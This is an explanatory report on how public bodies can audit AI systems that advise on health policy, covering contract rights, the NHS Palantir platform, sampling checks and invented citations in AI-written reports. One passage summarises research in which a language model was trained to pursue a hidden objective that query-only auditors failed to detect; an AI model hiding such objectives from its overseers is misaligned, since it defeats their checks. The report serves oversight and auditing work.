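A ministry could use different rules for ordinary times and outbreaks, but then somebody has to decide when an outbreak has begun. If the minister can decide alone, a ministry in a hurry could declare an outbreak to avoid review. A published trigger, such as a number of hospital admissions per week, would be harder to abuse, and an official outside the ministry could be allowed to act earlier if a new disease was spreading before admissions rose.

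Any policy that proceeds without review could also expire after a fixed period, such as four weeks, unless the committee confirms it. An expiry date works well for a screening rule, which a ministry can reverse, but less well for vaccines, because nobody can take back a dose. For vaccines, the ministry could release a quarter of the supply under the fallback plan and hold the rest until the review ends or waiting becomes more dangerous than an error.

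## What access and audit rights does a public body need?

In the vaccine example, the committee may be entitled to see only a 1,200-page document, or also a working copy of the system. This usually depends on the contract between the ministry and the supplier, which they may sign years before anyone appoints the committee. The contract matters even more where the law on high-risk AI does not cover advice about a whole population.

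### Five levels of access

An *audit right* is a power in law or contract to inspect, test or re-run a system and to obtain its records. Its value depends on what the reviewers can reach:

- *Outputs only.* The committee reads the recommendation and the evidence summary. It can compare a district's headcount with the census, but it can't tell what the system would have recommended if the vaccine reduced transmission by less.
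- *Repeated queries.* Reviewers change the inputs and see what comes out. If lowering the estimated effect on transmission from 60 to 50 percent moves doses from the young to the old, they have found a decisive claim. The drug company that took NICE to court over its Alzheimer's model wanted this kind of access.
- *Logs and data lineage.* These records contain the version that ran, the data it used, and who changed a setting and when. They could reveal that an official ran the ranking nine times and sent the minister only the ninth result.
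- *Model internals.* These are the code, the equations and, in a neural network, the parameters (the numbers it learned in training). A reviewer might discover that the code counts some hospital patients twice.
- *Development records.* Design documents, training data and the supplier's own test results can explain why the designers chose a proxy, such as cost for need, and whether they knew of its faults.

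Repeated queries can't cover every combination of settings. If the vaccine system has 20 settings with three possible values each, there are about 3.5 billion combinations, and an auditor who tried one every second would need about 110 years. Changing one setting at a time takes only 40 extra runs, but it would miss a fault that appears only when two settings change together.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need access to an AI model's internals and development records as well as the ability to query it. An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. Casper and colleagues argue that such tests reveal little about inputs that nobody tried and can mislead auditors about how a system works. Auditors also can't examine the system's parts separately, and when they find a fault, they learn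 little about how to fix it.

An experiment led by researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, gives this argument some support. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. The three teams that had the model's parameters and training data succeeded. The fourth could only send queries, and it failed. This is weak evidence because it concerns one model and one unsuccessful team. That team also lacked both the parameters and the data, so we can't tell which would have helped more.

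A health ministry would probably learn more from development records than from parameters. Obermeyer and colleagues, for example, could explain the racial bias in American hospital software because they knew what it had been designed to predict. How much a ministry can learn from the internals also depends on the system. An epidemic simulation may be a few hundred lines of equations that a statistician can read in a day, but the language model that writes the evidence summary may have billions of parameters, which nobody can read that way.

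How deep an audit should go also depends on how much the public body trusts the supplier. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI companies. The lowest is a time-limited check, and the highest is continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to deceive its auditors. A ministry could reasonably start near the lowest level, but it should keep the right to a deeper audit if a check finds something suspicious.

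### Rights to put in the contract

| Right | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| Notice of changes to the model before they take effect | The recommendation changes and nobody outside the supplier knows why |
| A frozen copy of the version that made the recommendation | The committee tests a different system from the one that advised the minister |
| Power to re-run that copy with altered inputs | Nobody can find out which claims are decisive |
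| Logs and data lineage | An official runs the system until it gives the answer he wants |
| Access for outside auditors | Only the people who built or bought the system can inspect it |
| Ownership of configurations | The ministry changes supplier and loses its weights, definitions and rules |
| Step-in rights, which let the ministry take over the service | The supplier goes bankrupt or stops work during an outbreak |
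| A tested exit | The ministry may leave but can't do so safely |

The committee needs a frozen copy of the system as it was when it made the recommendation. Suppose the system makes its recommendation on 1 March, the supplier corrects a fault on 4 March, and the committee starts work on 5 March. If the committee tests the live system, it will miss that fault, although the minister still has the faulty recommendation. The copy must include the data as well as the software, because hospitals send new records every day. Many simulations also use random numbers, so the supplier has to save the starting number, or seed, that makes a run repeatable.

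A contract that grants a right to re-run the system should also specify how many runs the supplier must provide and how quickly. If one run takes six hours and the committee wants 40, a single machine would need ten days, which is most of the review period. Four machines would need two and a half days.

The contract should require configurations to be kept in a format that other software can use. A ministry may own the file that contains its equity weights and its definition of a high-risk patient, but if only the supplier's software can read the file, the ministry will have to recreate it when it leaves that supplier.

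The best way to test whether the ministry can leave its software supplier is to try it on a small scale. Once a year, the ministry could move one district's data and rules to other software and check that the new software ranks the same options in the same order. If the move took three weeks, moving 50 districts one after another at that speed would take almost three years. Later moves would probably be quicker, but the ministry would know that a notice period of 90 days was far too short.

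### Trade secrets, security and privacy

A supplier may have spent years developing its simulation methods, and a rival could learn a lot from its code. Auditors could therefore inspect the code in a secure room, on a computer with no internet connection, after signing a confidentiality agreement. The supplier can check the auditors' notes for trade secrets before the notes leave the room, but it shouldn't be able to delete findings because they are embarrassing. The contract should name someone neutral to settle disputes. Auditors also need security clearance in advance, since obtaining it could use up the two weeks.

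Trade secrecy is a poor reason to withhold the equity weights, the discount rate or the list of options. The ministry should be the one choosing these, and publishing them would tell a competitor very little about the software.

The security objection is stronger. If a clinic knew exactly how the system allocated doses, it could exaggerate its case numbers to get more. A second copy of the system would also give thieves a second target. The frozen copy can stay on guarded servers. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could test a model's internals through a controlled connection that prevents them from copying the model. The ministry could publish its objective at once and delay publishing the thresholds that clinics might exploit.

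Patient privacy limits what auditors should see, but most checks don't require anyone's name. OpenSAFELY, a system developed at the University of Oxford, lets researchers write their analysis using dummy data. The software then runs the analysis on real patient records and gives the researchers only summary results. OpenSAFELY has supported more than 200 NHS research projects, according to Hansard's record of a parliamentary debate, *NHS Federated Data Platform* (2026). An auditor could use the same method to recalculate a disease rate. The method would work less well for finding false matches between two people's records. That check may require a few cleared staff to look at a sample of identifiable records.

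### The NHS contract with Palantir

England's NHS Federated Data Platform shows how such rights can work in practice, although it is data infrastructure and is not known to recommend national policy. *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?* (Powell, 2026) describes it as an overlay that lets staff see data from separate systems together without copying everything into one central database. Hospitals use it, for example, to schedule operations and manage waiting lists. In June 2026 the Department of Health and Social Care (2026) told Parliament that none of the platform's live products made automated decisions.

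NHS England awarded the contract in November 2023 to a group led by Palantir, a US data-analytics company. It was worth up to £330 million over seven years. According to NHS England's *Contract explainer*, the health service committed to only three years, from March 2024, with options to extend by two years, then one, then one more.

The same explainer describes considerable NHS rights over data. Each hospital trust or regional board controls access to its own version of the platform. Palantir may process data only as the NHS directs, and it may not sell NHS data or use them to train an AI model. The NHS can export data at any time and can take control of the service in an extreme event. The Department of Health and Social Care added that NHS England can suspend or end the contract for a breach, or end it "for convenience", meaning without having to prove that Palantir did anything wrong.

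The public had difficulty checking these terms. An MP told the April 2026 debate that 417 of the contract's 586 pages were blank when it was first published, and that campaigners had to bring a legal challenge to get a fuller version. Commercial confidentiality can justify withholding a price or a security measure, but outsiders need to read the exit terms to judge whether the NHS could leave the contract.

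Palantir's critics also object to its work for US immigration enforcement and the Israeli military, and to its founders' political views. The government responds that the NHS, not Palantir, controls the data. When she announced the award, then health secretary Atkins (2023) said hospital staff spent time every day on the phone and in meetings to join up information from separate systems. The government also credits the platform with extra operations and faster cancer diagnoses, though the evidence for this is disputed.

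### Who owns what the NHS built?

NHS England says it owns the intellectual property it commissions. This includes the products its staff build and the *canonical data model*, a common set of terms and formats for describing patients, beds, dates and so on. Palantir keeps the rights to Foundry, the existing software the platform runs on.

Martin Wrigley, a Liberal Democrat MP who has studied the contract, gave almost the opposite account in the April debate. He said that all specially written software belonged to the supplier and that the NHS would have nothing left when its subscription ended. He gave a milder description in June, when he told the Health and Social Care Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2026) that the NHS would take out what it had brought in, but that most of the rest "ends up being shared".

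Nigel Shadbolt, a computer scientist who chairs the Open Data Institute, told the same hearing that NHS experts had supplied much of the knowledge in the data model and that Palantir's engineers had also worked on it. He advised MPs to obtain a warranty that the model contained none of the supplier's intellectual property. Such a warranty would be sensible in any contract of this kind, because the ministry would learn of a problem while it could still negotiate.

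Clearly owning a product may not be enough to let a public body move it to another supplier. Matt Hennessy, the chief data officer for Greater Manchester's NHS, compared the platform to a bank vault that lends its customers tools. Customers who change banks can take what they have built but must leave the tools behind. Similarly, an NHS team that owns a scheduling product could still have to rebuild the parts that depend on Foundry.

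### Who could see identifiable records?

Before data go into some of the platform's national systems, they pass through a staging area where patients are still identifiable. Engineers used to apply for access to each dataset they needed there. Digital Health News' *Palantir to be granted ‘unlimited access’ to NHS patient data* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that NHS England planned to give some outside staff, including Palantir's, a broader "admin" role. According to an internal briefing from April, outside workers had found separate applications "too inconvenient", but the change could damage public confidence.

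NHS England replied that outsiders needed security clearance and a director's approval, and that it audited access regularly. Horton (2026) reports in *NHS England expands external access to patient data platform amid transparency concerns* that it had also accepted the briefing's proposals to cap the number of outside administrators, set time limits and hold regular reviews. Louis Mosley of Palantir UK said that "unlimited" referred to a technical permission in one staging environment, not to all NHS patient data.

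The plan exposed a mistake in the platform's data protection impact assessment, which stated that only NHS staff could see identifiable information. Nicola Byrne, the National Data Guardian, advises the health service on how it uses data. Her office had reviewed the assessment, but she said her office had not known that some contractors could also see this information (National Data Guardian, 2026). NHS England admitted the error and apologised, but said the contractors' access was technically necessary. Byrne, who has no power to investigate, replied that she could not independently verify this.

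Preet Kaur Gill, then the minister responsible, also apologised. She told MPs that the mistake was in the description of who had access, not in the access itself, and that the NHS could audit "who used what and for what purposes", according to Digital Health News' *Health minister apologises for NHSE error on FDP data access* (2026). If the NHS could do that, NHS England already held records showing that its document was wrong. A list of every account with access and each holder's employer would probably have exposed the error in an afternoon, but the guardian had no right to demand one.

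An MP in the April debate pointed out that the NHS both commissions the platform and is its main overseer, and suggested giving the guardian more powers or creating a separate oversight body. The programme's board would be a poor substitute, since NHS England's *Federated Data Platform Programme Board minutes* (2025) list a Palantir director among the members attending. Although the supplier's presence is useful for discussing delays, it is less useful when the board is considering whether the supplier has too much access.

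### Why the government stayed until 2029

Two parliamentary committees urged the government to leave Palantir's NHS contract at the end of the first three years. In June 2026 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called Britain's growing reliance on Palantir an "unacceptable point of weakness", according to *MPs’ warning over Palantir’s NHS contract welcomed* (2026) by DAUK, a doctors' association that campaigns against the contract. The Health and Social Care Committee also urged the government to leave in July. Health Tech World's *MPs urge health minister to drop Palantir data platform* (2026) reports that the committee cited public mistrust, doubts about the platform's effectiveness and the availability of alternatives.

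NHS England's contract with Palantir was due to end in early 2027 unless the government extended it, though MPs and journalists called this a "break clause". Ayub Bhayat, NHS England's director of data, told the health committee that Palantir had to receive notice by December 2026 if the contract was to end. He also said that the original procurement had taken more than 15 months, although a newer law might allow a different process. Another procurement of that length would have had to start by December 2025 to finish by March 2027, but NHS England did not expect to finish reviewing the contract until early autumn 2026.

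Meanwhile, the NHS was becoming more dependent on the platform. Ahmed (2026) told Parliament in *NHS* that, under a planning framework published in October 2025, all NHS providers were expected to join the platform and start using its main products by 2028/29. He had said in January that it was "not formally mandated", but hospitals had little reason to invest in alternatives. Hennessy told MPs that organisations with few digital tools of their own were most at risk of being locked in. He also said that the NHS had lost skilled data staff to redundancy and so relied more on suppliers' skills.

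In early November, Novara Media's *UK Government to Extend Palantir’s NHS Contract by Two Years* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that a government review had found switching suppliers within four months too disruptive. Palantir's defenders had similarly called a move to an untested alternative "a significant gamble", according to The Week's *Palantir’s controversial NHS contract*. Foxglove, which campaigns against the contract, called the four-month claim "nonsense", because the contract required Palantir to provide up to 24 months of bridging support after the contract ended.

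If Foxglove is right about that clause, the NHS could have let the contract end in March 2027 and still kept the service running until March 2029. But it would have had to start looking for a replacement immediately, and the bridging support might have come on worse terms than an extension.

On 16 November 2026 the government announced that the contract would continue until March 2029, the month the bridging support would have run out. James Frith, the health innovation minister, called the extension "a bridge, not the destination" (Stan, 2026, *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*). He said the NHS should avoid "being locked into any single technology", and that a new tender would start in the second half of 2027 and take about 18 months. He did not say whether Palantir could bid. Palantir called the decision "good news for patients and for the NHS".

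Campaigners disagreed about how much they had won. The New Arab's *UK says to end Palantir health service contract in 2029* reported that the Good Law Project, which brought the legal challenge over the blank pages, called it "an incredible government climbdown". Foxglove's Hegarty (2026), in *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029*, wrote that it looked "disturbingly like" the lock-in his group had warned about. DAUK's *Palantir* (2026) backed a call for an exit plan now, before the NHS chooses a new supplier.

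The timetable supports the call for an early exit plan. If the tender starts in July 2027 and takes 18 months, it will finish in January 2029, which leaves about two months to move every hospital to a new system. If it starts after September 2027, it will finish after the contract ends. Unless the 18 months include the handover, the government may have to rely on the bridging support or extend the contract again, which the original terms allowed until March 2031.

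Short extensions can also make switching suppliers look like a bad deal every time. Suppose a ministry pays its supplier £50 million a year, a rival would charge £40 million, and switching would cost £30 million. The ministry would save £10 million a year in fees, so switching would lose it £10 million over two years but save it £20 million over five. If it considers only the next two years at each extension, it will never switch. A government can avoid this by comparing suppliers over a longer period and starting each review early enough to run a tender.

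### Which rights did the NHS use?

| Right | On paper | By late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Audit who sees patient data | Yes | NHS England says it does so regularly, but the National Data Guardian could not verify the need for contractor access |
| Take control in an extreme event | Yes | No publicly known use |
| Suspend or end the contract for a breach | Yes | No publicly known use |
| End the contract for convenience | Yes | Not used |
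| Let the contract end after three years | Yes | The government extended it by two years |
| Move data and services to another supplier | Yes, with an exit schedule | No move yet, and campaigners want an exit plan |

A supplier that knows it could lose a contract has a reason to behave well, even if the customer never uses its right to leave. The NHS's right to leave gave Palantir that reason only if Palantir believed the NHS could carry on without it. NHS England's annual test of whether it can recover the service after an outage is valuable, but it involves restoring the same platform, not replacing it. The Department of Health and Social Care said in June 2026 that another supplier could "in principle" provide the same functions, given planning, time and resources. A trial move involving a few hospitals would have given ministers a much better estimate of the time and money needed to replace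 the platform.

### When the model belongs to a third company

Even a strong contract with the supplier may not cover every part of the system. In the vaccine example, the supplier could build the simulation but use another company's language model to read medical studies and write the evidence summary. The ministry would have no contract with that company, so it couldn't demand notice of changes, inspect the model or keep a frozen copy. If the company replaced the model a week after the recommendation, the committee couldn't repeat the work.

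This may already happen on the NHS platform, although not for national policy. Wrigley told MPs that the platform used AI from OpenAI and Anthropic. In August 2026 the Department of Health and Social Care confirmed that the platform had AI tools, such as ones that summarise information, but did not name the companies behind the models. One such tool uses a language model to draft letters for patients leaving hospital, and a clinician reviews each draft.

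The ministry could require its supplier to obtain the same audit rights from the model's owner. A large AI company might refuse because one health ministry is a small customer. The ministry should then at least require the supplier to save every instruction sent to the model and every answer it gave, so that reviewers can compare the answers with the original studies even after the model is no longer available.

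Regular testing can detect some unannounced changes. Suppose the ministry asks the model 200 questions about medical studies each week, and it normally gets 5 percent wrong, or about 10. If the error rate doubled, an alarm set at 17 errors would have about an 80 percent chance of catching the change each week, with a false alarm in about 2 percent of normal weeks. Smaller changes are harder to find. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that tests based only on the text of a model's answers struggled to detect subtle cases of a company secretly substituting another model.

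A ministry can also use an *open-weight* model, whose developer lets others download the parameters. The ministry could then keep an unchanged copy on its own servers and let auditors examine it, although the developer might not release the training data. If the best model is available only through a company's service, the ministry can limit it to work that people can check, such as finding a vaccine trial's published result. The ministry should not use it to produce the transmission estimate used to decide who is vaccinated first.

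## How much of a thousand-page evidence summary can a committee check?

Audit rights help only if the committee has time to use them. In the vaccine example, reading the 1,200-page evidence summary at two minutes a page would take each member 40 hours. If each of the 12 members can spare 10 hours during the two weeks, the committee has 120 hours in total, but no member can read more than a quarter of the document.

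Checking is slower than reading. If comparing one claim with its source takes 15 minutes, the committee could check 480 of the 6,000 claims, or 8 percent, in 120 hours, with no time left to read the rest. The members could instead divide the document and read 100 pages each, which would take 40 hours altogether and leave 80 hours to check 320 claims. But no member would have read the whole summary, so they could easily miss a contradiction between pages 90 and 1,100.

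Fifteen minutes per claim is an assumption, but real checks have taken roughly that long. According to Gizmodo's *RFK Jr.’s ‘Make America Healthy Again’ Report Cites Fake Studies*, reporters at NOTUS, a US news outlet, spent five days checking the 522 citations in a government report. If the two bylined reporters worked eight hours a day on nothing else, they spent about nine minutes on each citation. In *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews* (Hempel, Sysawang and colleagues, 2026), two specialists took between 10 minutes and an hour to assess each short AI-written answer to a health question. If the committee needed 30 minutes per claim, it would check only 240 claims, or 4 percent.

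Established bodies don't expect their members to check everything. NICE pays an independent academic group to criticise a company's evidence before its committee meets, and FDA staff write their own assessment of a company's data for the agency's advisory committees. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, cited more than 14,000 studies in its 2021 report on climate science and received about 78,000 comments on the drafts from outside experts and governments. Government delegates then spent two weeks approving a summary of about 40 pages, line by line. A vaccine committee doesn't have years or thousands of volunteers, but it can similarly have staff go through the full document while members concentrate on the claims that determine the recommendation.

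### What a random sample can reveal

Suppose that a fraction *p* of the claims is false and the committee checks *n* claims picked at random. Each check has a 1 − p chance of landing on a true claim, so the chance that all of them are true is (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding at least one false claim is therefore:

> 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1 percent of the claims are false, 300 checks will find at least one of them with a probability of 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent. Those checks take 75 hours. Sampling is good at detecting widespread carelessness, but it is very poor at finding a single error:

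| False claims among the 6,000 | Chance that 300 random checks find at least one |
|---|---|
| 600 | Over 99.9% |
| 60 | 95% |
| 6 | 26% |
| 1 | 5% |

If the only false claim is the estimate of how much the vaccine reduces transmission, the committee will probably miss it. To have a 95 percent chance of catching it, the members would need to check 5,700 claims, which would take 1,425 hours, about 12 times the hours they have.

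A sample with no errors can also leave many false claims undetected. If 1 percent of the claims were false, a random sample of 300 would contain no errors only about 5 percent of the time, so a committee that finds none can be fairly confident that the error rate is below about 1 percent. But an error rate of 1 percent across 6,000 claims would mean 60 false claims, any of which could be decisive.

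*Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026), a practical guide for researchers, recommends checking a random 10 to 15 percent of citations and distrusting the whole review if fewer than 90 percent are accurate. In the vaccine example, checking that share of the claims would take 150 to 225 hours. A fixed percentage is a poor way to set the sample size, because the number of checks matters much more than the share of the document they cover. With 300 random checks, a committee can estimate the error rate almost as precisely for 60,000 claims as for 6,000. The 90 percent threshold would also let through a summary with 600 false claims. The guide's advice to check the source of every major claim, whether or not it is in the sample, is more useful here.

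Picking random pages and checking every claim on them may save time, but it is less reliable than picking claims one by one, because errors often occur together, for example when the system misreads a table. With five claims per page, 60 pages would also give 300 checks. If all 60 false claims are on 12 pages, however, 60 random pages have only about a 46 percent chance of including any of them, compared with 95 percent for 300 claims picked one by one. The committee should draw the sample itself after the ministry has handed over the final document. Otherwise the ministry could check the selected claims with special care and neglect the rest.

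### How to find the decisive claims

If 40 claims are decisive, checking each once takes 10 hours. A random sample of 300 claims would include only about two of them.

Finding the decisive estimates is harder, but the committee's staff can look for them by re-running the frozen copy of the system with altered inputs. Suppose that vaccinating young people first saves 30 lives for every percentage point by which the vaccine cuts transmission, and that vaccinating the oldest first saves 1,650 lives however much it cuts transmission. The evidence summary estimates the cut at 60 percent, so the system recommends starting with the young, which would save 1,800 lives. The two plans tie at 55 percent. If the trials are consistent with anything from 45 to 70 percent, the estimate is decisive, because a plausible error would reverse the recommendation. Staff should take that range from the trials,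 since a summary that misreports an estimate may also misreport its uncertainty.

Testing every input separately could take too long. With 400 inputs, a high and a low value for each and six hours per run, four machines would need 50 days. Staff can save time by testing the inputs in groups:

1. Divide the 400 inputs into 20 groups of 20.
2. In each run, change every input in one group in the direction that hurts the recommended plan, as far as the evidence allows.
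3. If the recommendation stays the same, set that group aside.
4. If it changes, test the inputs in that group one at a time.

If five groups reverse the recommendation, this takes 20 runs for the groups and 100 for their inputs, which four machines could finish in seven and a half days. That is more than half of the two-week review, so the ministry should have the tests done before the review begins and let the committee repeat some of them. Staff also need to know which direction of change in each input hurts the recommended plan. This is usually obvious for a cost, but less so for an input that affects several plans at once.

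Some claims that decide the recommendation never enter the model as numbers. For example, the system may have dropped a plan because of a claim in the summary that rural clinics could not store the vaccine. Changing the model's numerical inputs would not reveal this. Reviewers would have to start from the recommendation and find out why the system rejected each alternative and which source supports that reason.

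The system could also list the decisive claims itself within minutes, but its list can omit claims that are wrong. For example, if the system treats a doubtful transmission estimate as certain, it will never vary that estimate in its tests, so the estimate will not appear on the list.

If staff make a second list without seeing the system's, the committee can roughly estimate how many claims are missing from both. Suppose the system lists 40 decisive claims, the staff list 30, and 24 are on both lists. The system found 24 of the staff's 30, or 80 percent. If it also found 80 percent of all decisive claims, there are about 50 in total. The two lists contain 46 different claims, so about four are still missing. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The estimate will be too low if some claims are hard for both the system and staff to find.

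Small errors can also add up. If ten claims each exaggerate the recommended plan's benefit by 20 lives, correcting all ten would reverse the recommendation, but correcting only one would not. Random sampling can help detect this if reviewers record which plan each error favours. If errors were equally likely to favour either plan, the chance that all eight errors in a sample would favour the recommended one is about 0.4 percent.

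### Four kinds of fault

The best way to check a summary depends on what might be wrong with it:

| Fault | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | The summary cites a trial that nobody ran | Search for the exact title, look in the journal's table of contents, ask the named authors |
| Real source misreported | The summary describes a study of students as a study of children | Read the source |
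| Relevant study left out | The summary omits a trial that found no effect on transmission | Compare the references with a list of studies known to be relevant |
| Sound studies wrongly combined | The system counts two articles about one trial as two trials | Redo the calculation |

Invented sources are the easiest fault to eliminate. If the summary cites 2,000 sources and each takes two minutes to look up, a librarian could look up all of them in about 67 hours, or under two working weeks. The committee therefore doesn't need to rely on a sample, and it could refuse to start its review until the ministry has had every source looked up.

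Finding a misreported source takes longer because someone has to read and understand the source. Moghaddam and Alipour, whose guidelines appear below, suggest that an AI tool should cite the page or section that supports each judgement about whether to include a study. Doing the same for every claim in the summary would save a lot of time. If it cut the average check from 15 minutes to 5, the committee could check 1,440 claims in 120 hours, which is still only 24 percent of the summary's claims.

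A summary can leave out relevant studies even if every claim in it is true, so checking the claims won't reveal omissions. The committee can instead ask specialists to list, say, 20 relevant studies before they see the summary, then look for those studies in its references. By the same sampling formula, if the summary leaves out 14 percent of the relevant studies and the 20 are typical of the rest, there is a 95 percent chance that at least one of the 20 will be missing. But specialists tend to remember large, famous trials, which an AI system is also likely to find, so the list should include small trials and trials from places or groups that researchers rarely study.

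If a study is missing, the committee should find out whether the AI agent never found it or found it but left it out of its final list. *MetaSyn* (2026), a test of AI agents on 86 published analyses that combine the results of several studies, distinguishes between these cases. One agent's search found 91.7 percent of the relevant studies, and another's found 72.3 percent. An agent that never found a trial needs a better search, but if it found the trial and dropped it, reviewers need to see the reason, which may be a good one. They can tell which happened only if the system has kept a record of everything it found.

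Combining studies wrongly can produce a false result from correct numbers. Suppose a trial with 100 participants finds that a vaccine cuts transmission by 50 percent, and one with 10,000 finds 20 percent. A simple average is 35 percent, but weighting the trials by size gives about 20 percent. A reviewer who checked the summary's figures for each trial against the originals would find no mistake. Redoing the calculation would reveal the error, but a statistician would also have to judge whether the trials should be combined. If one measured how many vaccinated people fell ill and the other how many infected someone else, no average of the two would be a sensible estimate of transmission.

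### Invented studies in two government reports

Two governments published health reports in May 2025 that cited studies nobody had written. Journalists found the false citations in both.

On 22 May, Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s Make America Healthy Again Commission issued a report on chronic disease in American children. A week later, NOTUS's *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don't Exist* revealed that seven of the report's sources appeared not to exist. The reporters had searched for exact titles, checked the contents pages of journals and written to the researchers named as authors. Katherine Keyes, an epidemiologist, replied that she had not written the paper on adolescent anxiety that the report attributed to her. A Google search for the title of a paper on asthma drugs led only to the report.

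The seven invented sources were 1.3 percent of the 522 citations. A committee that checked a random 8 percent of the citations, the same share as in the vaccine example, would have had about a 44 percent chance of finding at least one invented source.

NOTUS also found that the report had described some real studies incorrectly. The report cited a review of antidepressants as evidence that therapy alone was at least as effective as psychiatric drugs. Joanne McKenzie, one of the review's statisticians, said the review had not included psychotherapy. Mariana Figueiro said her study of screen time and sleep, which the report used as evidence about children, had been done in college students. A librarian who checked only that the papers existed would have missed both errors.

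The government removed the seven references and said that "minor citation and formatting errors" had not affected the report's substance. But the claim about therapy misdescribed a real study, which is more than a citation or formatting error. NOTUS did not establish whether AI had produced the false references. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist, told PolitiFact that without disclosure or verification, readers could not know whether the information was based on real evidence.

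Newfoundland and Labrador's health workforce plan is more like a recommending system's evidence summary, because it combined a forecasting model with evidence about policies. The consulting firm Deloitte wrote the 526-page document for nearly $1.6 million. The Government of Newfoundland and Labrador's *Provincial Government Releases Health Human Resources Plan* (2025) announced ten-year projections for 21 occupations and more than 100 recommendations.

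The plan had been public for almost six months when the Independent, a local news site unrelated to the British newspaper, reported that at least four of the plan's citations did not exist or appeared not to. For the article, *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I*, the site's reporter contacted the named authors. Deloitte had cited Martha MacLeod, a retired nursing professor, and her colleagues for the cost-effectiveness of a programme to retain rural nurses. MacLeod replied that her team had never done such an analysis or had the financial data to do one. Gail Tomblin Murphy, another named author, had worked with only three of her six supposed co-authors.

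Another false citation supported the claim that the pandemic had increased respiratory therapists' workload and stress, which few readers would have questioned. The reference's link worked but led to a different article. The journal's owner later confirmed that it had never published the cited paper, according to The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*. A reviewer who checked only surprising claims, or only whether the links worked, would have missed the false citation.

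Deloitte said it had "selectively used" AI to support a small number of citations and that correcting them did not affect the findings. The health department told Ricochet in 2026 that the plan's long-term value lay in its forecasting model, which the errors had not affected. That may be true of the forecasts, but two of the false citations supported claims that retention payments and local recruitment save money, which concern what the province should do about a shortage. Claims of this kind could well be decisive in the vaccine example.

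When the first questions arrived, the province asked Deloitte to check its own citations. A resident then complained to the province's accounting regulator, which decided in May 2026 that it had no jurisdiction because the province had hired Deloitte's consulting company rather than its registered accounting firm. A ministry that wants an outside check of an evidence summary therefore has to arrange one itself, preferably by writing a pre-publication check into the contract.

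### How accurate are AI-written evidence reviews?

The results range from very poor to better than human researchers, mostly because the tests involve different tasks. Many of the tests use reviews by Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical research, as the standard. These are *systematic reviews*, in which researchers look for all the studies on a question using a method fixed in advance.

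Chatbots left out many of the relevant studies when they had to find them on their own. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, gave three chatbots questions from 20 new Cochrane reviews and asked them to find the original research. They collected 720 answers in July 2026. An average answer cited 39.2 percent of the studies in the Cochrane review:

| Chatbot | Share of Cochrane's studies in an average answer |
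|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 63.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.3% |

Asking repeatedly turned up more studies, but all 720 answers together included only 74.2 percent of the 442. GPT-5.5 also tended to cite the same studies each time, so agreement between its answers is not good evidence that it found every relevant study.

The odds that a chatbot would cite a trial rose by 50 percent with each doubling in the number of participants. Large trials usually deserve more weight, so omitting small ones may not change the average effect much. But the only trial of a vaccine in pregnant women or remote villages may be small, and a national plan has to include those people. Liu and colleagues used ordinary chat rather than the "deep research" modes, which search for longer and might have done better.

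A purpose-built system called otto-SR performed far better on a narrower task. It screened lists of articles for inclusion in a review, so it did not depend on a chatbot's own search. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, a preprint, reports that otto-SR kept 96.7 percent of the relevant articles, compared with 81.7 percent for graduate-level human researchers. Its data extraction was 93.1 percent accurate, compared with 79.7 percent for the humans. When the team used it to redo 12 Cochrane reviews, it found 114 eligible studies where the original reviewers had found 64. The new data changed whether the main result was statistically significant in three reviews. Two people checked every discrepancy, so this is evidence for AI with careful human checking, not for AI alone.

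An accuracy of 93.1 percent would still leave 414 errors if the vaccine summary contained 6,000 extracted figures. Human accuracy would leave about 1,200, so having people write the summary instead would not solve the problem.

Accuracy also depends on what the system has to extract. *ARISMA* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) cites a study in which AI models were good at reporting the number of people in each group of a trial, but their accuracy on means and standard deviations was as low as 24 to 56 percent. It also cites research that found AI summaries were nearly five times as likely as human ones to generalise too broadly. For example, a summary might report that a vaccine "works in adults" when the trial included only adults under 50.

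AI is even less reliable at judging how much to trust a trial. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment* found that one model agreed with Cochrane's experts on about 75 percent of judgements about bias in 29 trials. Human raters often disagree on these judgements too, so some of the differences may not be the model's mistakes.

In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could get from a question to the right conclusion. They asked eight AI systems more than 9,000 questions from Cochrane reviews and stopped them from finding the reviews. They then split each answer into separate facts and scored it from 0 to 1, based on how well the Cochrane review supported those facts and how fully the answer covered the facts in the review's conclusion. The best system scored 0.337. Consumer tools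 that could find the reviews online scored between 0.361 and 0.522, and some of their conclusions contradicted the reviews.

The test gave no credit for a true fact that Cochrane had not mentioned, and two medical experts who judged the same facts agreed only 69 percent of the time on whether the review supported them. A score of 0.337 therefore does not mean that two-thirds of the answer was false. It does suggest that a ministry should not treat an AI-written conclusion as a substitute for a systematic review, even if each sentence in it has a real source.

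Invented references are now a small share of published citations, but they are common enough to matter. *GhostCite* (2026) reports an automatic check of 2.2 million citations in computer science papers, which flagged 2,530, or about one in 900, because their details did not match a known source. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) conservatively estimates that there were 146,932 invented citations in research papers in 2025 alone. At a rate of one in 900, a summary with 2,000 references would contain about two.

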